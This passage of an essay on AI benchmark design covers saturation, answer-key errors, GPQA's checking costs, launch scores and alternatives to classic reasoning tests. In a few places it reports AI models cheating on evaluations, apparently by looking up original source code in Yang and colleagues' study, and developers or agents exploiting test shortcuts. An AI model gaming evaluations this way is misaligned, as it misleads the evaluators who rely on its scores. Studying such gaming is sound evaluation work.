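The zeros also depend on how much work the models did. Each run could last up to six hours, but GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 16 calls, which cost 33 cents per program. MirrorCode's evaluators spent hundreds or thousands of dollars on some runs, and a model rebuilt a 16,000-line program almost perfectly. The budget may not explain the whole difference, because the benchmarks differ in other ways, such as MirrorCode showing models some of the tests. Still, a failed attempt that cost 33 cents is poor evidence that a task will stay hard for long.

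### Wrong answers in the key

The harder a question is, the fewer people can tell whether its recorded answer is right. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the recorded answers. The exam's organisers later had experts review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%. The two figures come from different methods, and experts can disagree about a correct answer. Still, if 18% of the answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score only about 82% in those subjects.

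Errors in the answer key can mislead evaluators long before a model reaches that ceiling. Suppose a share *e* of the recorded answers is wrong and the model never matches a wrong one. Once its score passes 1 − 2*e*, more than half of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, this happens above a score of 90%, when most people would already suspect saturation. If 18% are wrong, it happens above 64%, when the test still seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

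Wei writes in *Successful language model evals* that he used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, for a long time. He stopped when GPT-4 became good enough that, if its answer differed from the answer key, the key was more likely to be wrong.

Better models also make such errors easier to find. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that models can now inspect tasks, tests and solutions at a depth that was too expensive until recently. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after an AI-assisted review. But a model that can reliably find mistakes in a test can probably solve much of it too, so designers may discover the errors at about the time the test is beaten.

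### What GPQA's two years cost

GPQA's questions went through this checking before launch. According to the 2023 paper, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. Each question was then tried by two other specialists in the same field and by three skilled people from other fields, who could use the web. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, even though the outsiders spent more than half an hour per question on average. The outsiders' attempts alone took more than 670 hours for the 448 questions in the main set. GPQA Diamond is the subset on which the specialists agreed with the key and most of the outsiders failed.

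The authors also looked for shortcuts in the questions. shash42 praises them for training models to exploit such patterns and using the results to remove problematic questions.

GPQA lasted about two years, by Greg Burnham's estimate. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* uses it to show that a benchmark can outlast a major change in how AI works, such as the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 38.8% when the test came out. The five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data score between 82.9% and 87.7%. The top score also suggests that the answer key is mostly correct, because no more than about 12% of its answers can be wrong unless the model reproduced some of the mistakes.

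So much checking kept the test small. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, while Wei recommends at least 1,000, and perhaps more for multiple choice. He calls GPQA a good benchmark but finds it hard to use because scores change with the wording of the prompt. Because models can guess, a four-option question whose difficulty matches the model's capability gives only 60% as much information as one that can't be guessed, so the test needs about two-thirds more questions for the same precision.

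Wei is thinking of researchers who test a model repeatedly during training and need to see small improvements. For them, a thousand moderately well-checked questions may be better than 198 excellent ones. For someone comparing models released two years apart, the improvement is so large that a few points of noise hardly matter, and a correct answer key is more important than a large number of questions.

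### Do harder items always cost more?

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that the cost of keeping a benchmark useful rises ever faster as AI improves. In their model, a test item distinguishes between the best systems only if its difficulty is close to their ability, and it does this less well if it has leaked or developers have tuned their systems for it. Designers must therefore keep replacing old items with harder ones, which only a shrinking group of experts can write.

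Esposito and Zhang assume the rising cost rather than derive it from their model. The assumption fits GPQA well, since a harder chemistry question needs a better chemist to write it and another to check it. It fits ProgramBench badly, because the difficult work was programming that people had already done for other reasons, at no cost to the benchmark's designers. An AI agent compiled these existing programs and wrote nearly 249,000 tests for them, using the original programs' behaviour as the answer key.

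Esposito and Zhang also argue that private companies will spend too little on good tests because others share the benefits. A company that keeps a quarter of the value its test creates will stop improving the test when another dollar of spending would still produce four dollars of total benefit. This argument doesn't depend on hard items becoming more expensive, and it supports public funding even for cheap tests.

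### Tasks that take people weeks

Making tasks longer is an easy way to make them harder, but it also makes the human baseline expensive. Suppose a designer pays three engineers $100 an hour to attempt each of 30 tasks. The baseline costs $1.44 million if each task takes four weeks, compared with $9,000 if each takes an hour.

Designers therefore tend to estimate the human times, as MirrorCode's did, but these estimates are too rough for tracking time horizons. A cheaper way to get real times is to use work that people have already completed and billed for, although the records may not show how many hours went into meetings or corrections.

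Long tasks also often produce work that is hard to mark. Even a simple-sounding judgement can be unreliable. Yang and colleagues gave some models internet access and asked nine AI judges whether each run had cheated, mainly by looking up the original source code. For the three stronger models, a majority of judges reported cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, but the judges disagreed on 40% to 57%. The researchers blocked internet access instead of relying on the judges. AI judges may well disagree even more about whether a report is good enough to publish, which is a much vaguer question than whether a model looked something up.

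Human experts can mark such work, but they are too slow and expensive for a developer who wants a score every night during training. Their speed and cost matter little for a test that evaluators run twice a year on the five best models.

### Hard tasks that nobody needs done

A designer can also make a test hard by making it strange. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* reports Press's warning against this. He asks whether a system that solved the benchmark would make a person more productive. A system that fixes reported bugs would, but one that sorts sentences into 19 kinds of sentiment wouldn't. Wei makes a similar criticism of a benchmark he built. Its tasks, which included recommending films and closing brackets correctly, were difficult for models, and scores improved steadily with model size, but a high score supported no important conclusion about a model's intelligence.

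Trick questions are an extreme case. Burnham noted in a May 2026 article for Epoch AI that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one of his favourite grade-school problems wrong, and that people do too. Some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. A collection of such questions can show that AI isn't infallible, but Burnham suspects that it has little practical importance, because models are more likely to catch such mistakes during a larger task.

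A benchmark with realistic tasks can also fail to measure what people need if its marking is too simple. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the people who maintain the software projects would have rejected many of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR cautions that the comparison isn't quite fair, since the models had one attempt while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. Adding a maintainer's review would make the benchmark harder and more useful, but each score would be slow and expensive to produce.

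### What do long-lasting benchmarks have in common?

Akhtar and colleagues looked for design choices that might explain why 29 of their 60 benchmarks were highly saturated by the index described earlier and the others weren't.

Older benchmarks were saturated slightly more often (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The study may understate the effect of age because it left out benchmarks without an up-to-date leaderboard, and people tend to stop updating a leaderboard once a test no longer separates the best models.

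Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the index is 0.97 for a test of 200 items and 0.78 for one of 10,000. This difference is valid because larger tests measure small gaps between models more precisely, but it gives no reason to think that models will take longer to master larger tests.

Tests written by experts were less saturated than other tests of a similar age. But experts probably also write harder questions, so the study can't separate the effect of their care from the effect of difficulty. Crowdsourced tests were older on average, so comparing the two groups without accounting for age is misleading.

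Akhtar and colleagues found no evidence that private test sets, whose questions the designers keep secret, protect against saturation, and a summary of their study lists this protection as a myth. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, and two is about the number expected if secrecy had no effect.

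Saturation also doesn't show whether secrecy has worked. Designers keep questions private so that models can't score well by memorising the answers. If models get better at the subject, they should saturate a private test too, and their scores will be easier to believe. Wei passes on a suggestion from the computer scientist Chris Manning to publish one set of questions, keep a similar set private and watch for models that do much better on the public one. Evaluators can then detect leaks while keeping the convenience of a public test.

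Replacing old questions with equally hard new ones removes the benefit of leaked answers but doesn't restore any headroom. LiveBench regularly replaces questions to prevent contamination, but it had an index of 0.99 with its best models at about 79%.

The study compares existing benchmarks at one moment, so it can't show what would have happened if a designer had made a different choice. To find out by experiment, designers could write a large pool of questions, divide it at random into a public and a private half, and follow the scores on both for two years. They could also test expert checking by assigning each question at random to one reviewer or five.

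The index is also not very useful for deciding how hard to make a test, because it doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation. Every model scores zero on ProgramBench's main measure, which would give that measure an index of 1, the highest possible value.

### Should scores start near zero?

Press recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark launches. Chen's *State of Benchmarks* also quotes him urging designers to imagine a launch score of −200%, meaning questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold. In a Hacker News comment, he wrote that all benchmarks eventually become saturated and that SWE-bench Verified was saturated at 93.9%.

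On a test with a slope of 0.3, models that improve by 15 ECI points a year take about a year longer to reach 50% if they score 0.1% at launch instead of 10%. But the test also measures them much less precisely at launch, because each item gives about 90 times less information at a score of 0.1% than at 10%.

In practice, a low launch score has been a poor guide to how long a test will last.

| Benchmark | Best early score | Later score | Time between |
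|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 87.7% | 20 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 50.0% (with tools) | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% | 97.6% | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 84.6% | 10 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% | 62.7% | under 6 months |

The tests that started lowest rose fastest. Five famous examples can't establish a rule, and these tests differ in more than their starting scores. For example, GPQA's first months came before AI progress sped up in 2024, and Epoch AI corrected many of the FrontierMath problems after the benchmark was in use. But the table does show that a starting score near zero doesn't guarantee a test will last long. That also depends on how fast scores rise once models begin to solve it.

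shash42 objects to Press's advice for a different reason. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will look for the easiest way to raise their scores on it, so a designer should try to keep scores low *after* people have optimised for the test. shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on similar items until it scores 90%, and asking what that model still couldn't do. Designers can also try this in practice, by training a small model on the test's format or asking a coding agent to look for exploits.

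The criterion must be applied carefully, because practice also raises scores on a good test. A model trained on thousands of mathematics problems should do better on new ones, and this improvement isn't a flaw in the test. The designer has to find out whether the trained model learned the intended ability or only a trick. shash42 points out that the two kinds of advice are compatible, and that Press had warned about some of these problems in a less-noticed part of his post.

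Press's advice best suits a benchmark meant to give researchers a target for the next year or two, or to show what AI can't yet do. It doesn't suit someone choosing between this month's models. shash42's check matters most for a test that people will use to measure progress for years, since developers will have time to find its weaknesses. For a single experiment on a current model, it's enough to check that the model didn't use a shortcut in that experiment.

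### Four features to give up

The classic reasoning benchmark uses only text, takes an expert no more than a few hours, is easy to mark and contains tasks on which experts still beat AI. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham argues that this combination no longer works and that designers must give up at least one of the four features. The examples in the table are his.

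| Feature to give up | Example | Main difficulty for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching furniture parts to steps in the instructions | AI may catch up quickly |
| Short tasks | A long series of card games, or writing a C compiler | Expensive runs and human baselines |
| Easy marking | A law review article or a short story for a contest | Slow judges who may disagree |
| Experts who beat AI | Unsolved mathematics, or making programs run faster | No human solution to check against |

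The easiest choice is to drop the requirement that a benchmark use only text. Burnham's colleagues bought a piece of furniture, photographed the labelled parts and asked models in which assembly step each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%. Burnham thinks one person could still build an interesting test of this kind in a week. Such a test suits an evaluator who wants to find a current weakness quickly and doesn't mind if the test is obsolete in a year.

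Longer tasks help measure how much work AI can do without supervision. But length alone doesn't keep a benchmark from being beaten quickly. GraphWalks tests whether a model can keep track of a large amount of data at once. Claude Mythos reached 80% on it, when earlier models had scored below 40%.

For work that is hard to grade, Burnham recommends using institutions in which people already judge each other's work. The official judges at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. An AI system could also submit a paper to a conference or a story to a contest. Such a test comes close to measuring whether people value the work, so it is a good choice for predicting AI's effect on a profession. It is less useful for measuring small improvements, because a contest gives few results and its standard varies with the other entries.

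Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have no fixed top score, so models can keep improving after they pass the best human. One of Burnham's examples is PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent has ten hours on one processor to train a small language model. The best result was 51.1%, and he sees no reason for scores to stop there.

shash42 uses the same benchmark as an example of a misleading test. It is meant to show progress towards AI that improves itself. But ten hours is too short for many training methods, so the best agents usually train the small model on text written by a stronger one. A company building the world's best model has no stronger one to copy. Burnham is right that the test has no human ceiling, and shash42 is right that a higher score may say little about self-improvement. A designer could settle part of the dispute by running the test again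 without access to stronger models' outputs.

### Trial versions, larger tasks and unsolved problems

A designer can find out cheaply how hard a test will be by running a small trial version. If a model can do half of the tasks, there is only about a 1-in-5,000 chance that it will solve two or fewer of a random sample of 20. The trial would reveal a badly misjudged difficulty before the designer paid for hundreds of items, but it couldn't distinguish a true score of 30% from one of 40%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* also recommends starting small, because changes early in a product's development tend to have large effects that even a small, imperfect test can detect.

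The designer should include the newest model in the trial, give it a generous budget, and repeat the trial shortly before launch. MirrorCode's builders still had time to add larger programs when they discovered that AI could do many of their first tasks.

Tasks whose size can be increased at will suit organisations that want to measure the same ability for years, because the designer can add larger tasks as models improve and keep some smaller ones to link the old scores to the new. The designer can also cover a wide range of difficulty without finding better and better experts. However, a bigger task may only test more of the same skill. Yang and colleagues also point out that their automatic method for producing tasks could produce training data, so developers could use it to train models for the test.

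Unsolved problems avoid several drawbacks of hard benchmarks. They need no human baseline, and they need no answer key if a computer can check proposed solutions. If people already wanted a problem solved, there is also no need to argue that the result is useful. Unsolved problems are the best choice for testing whether AI can produce new knowledge, but suitable ones are hard to find, and most models will solve none of them. On FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five models solved none, so the benchmark couldn't show which of those four was best at mathematics.
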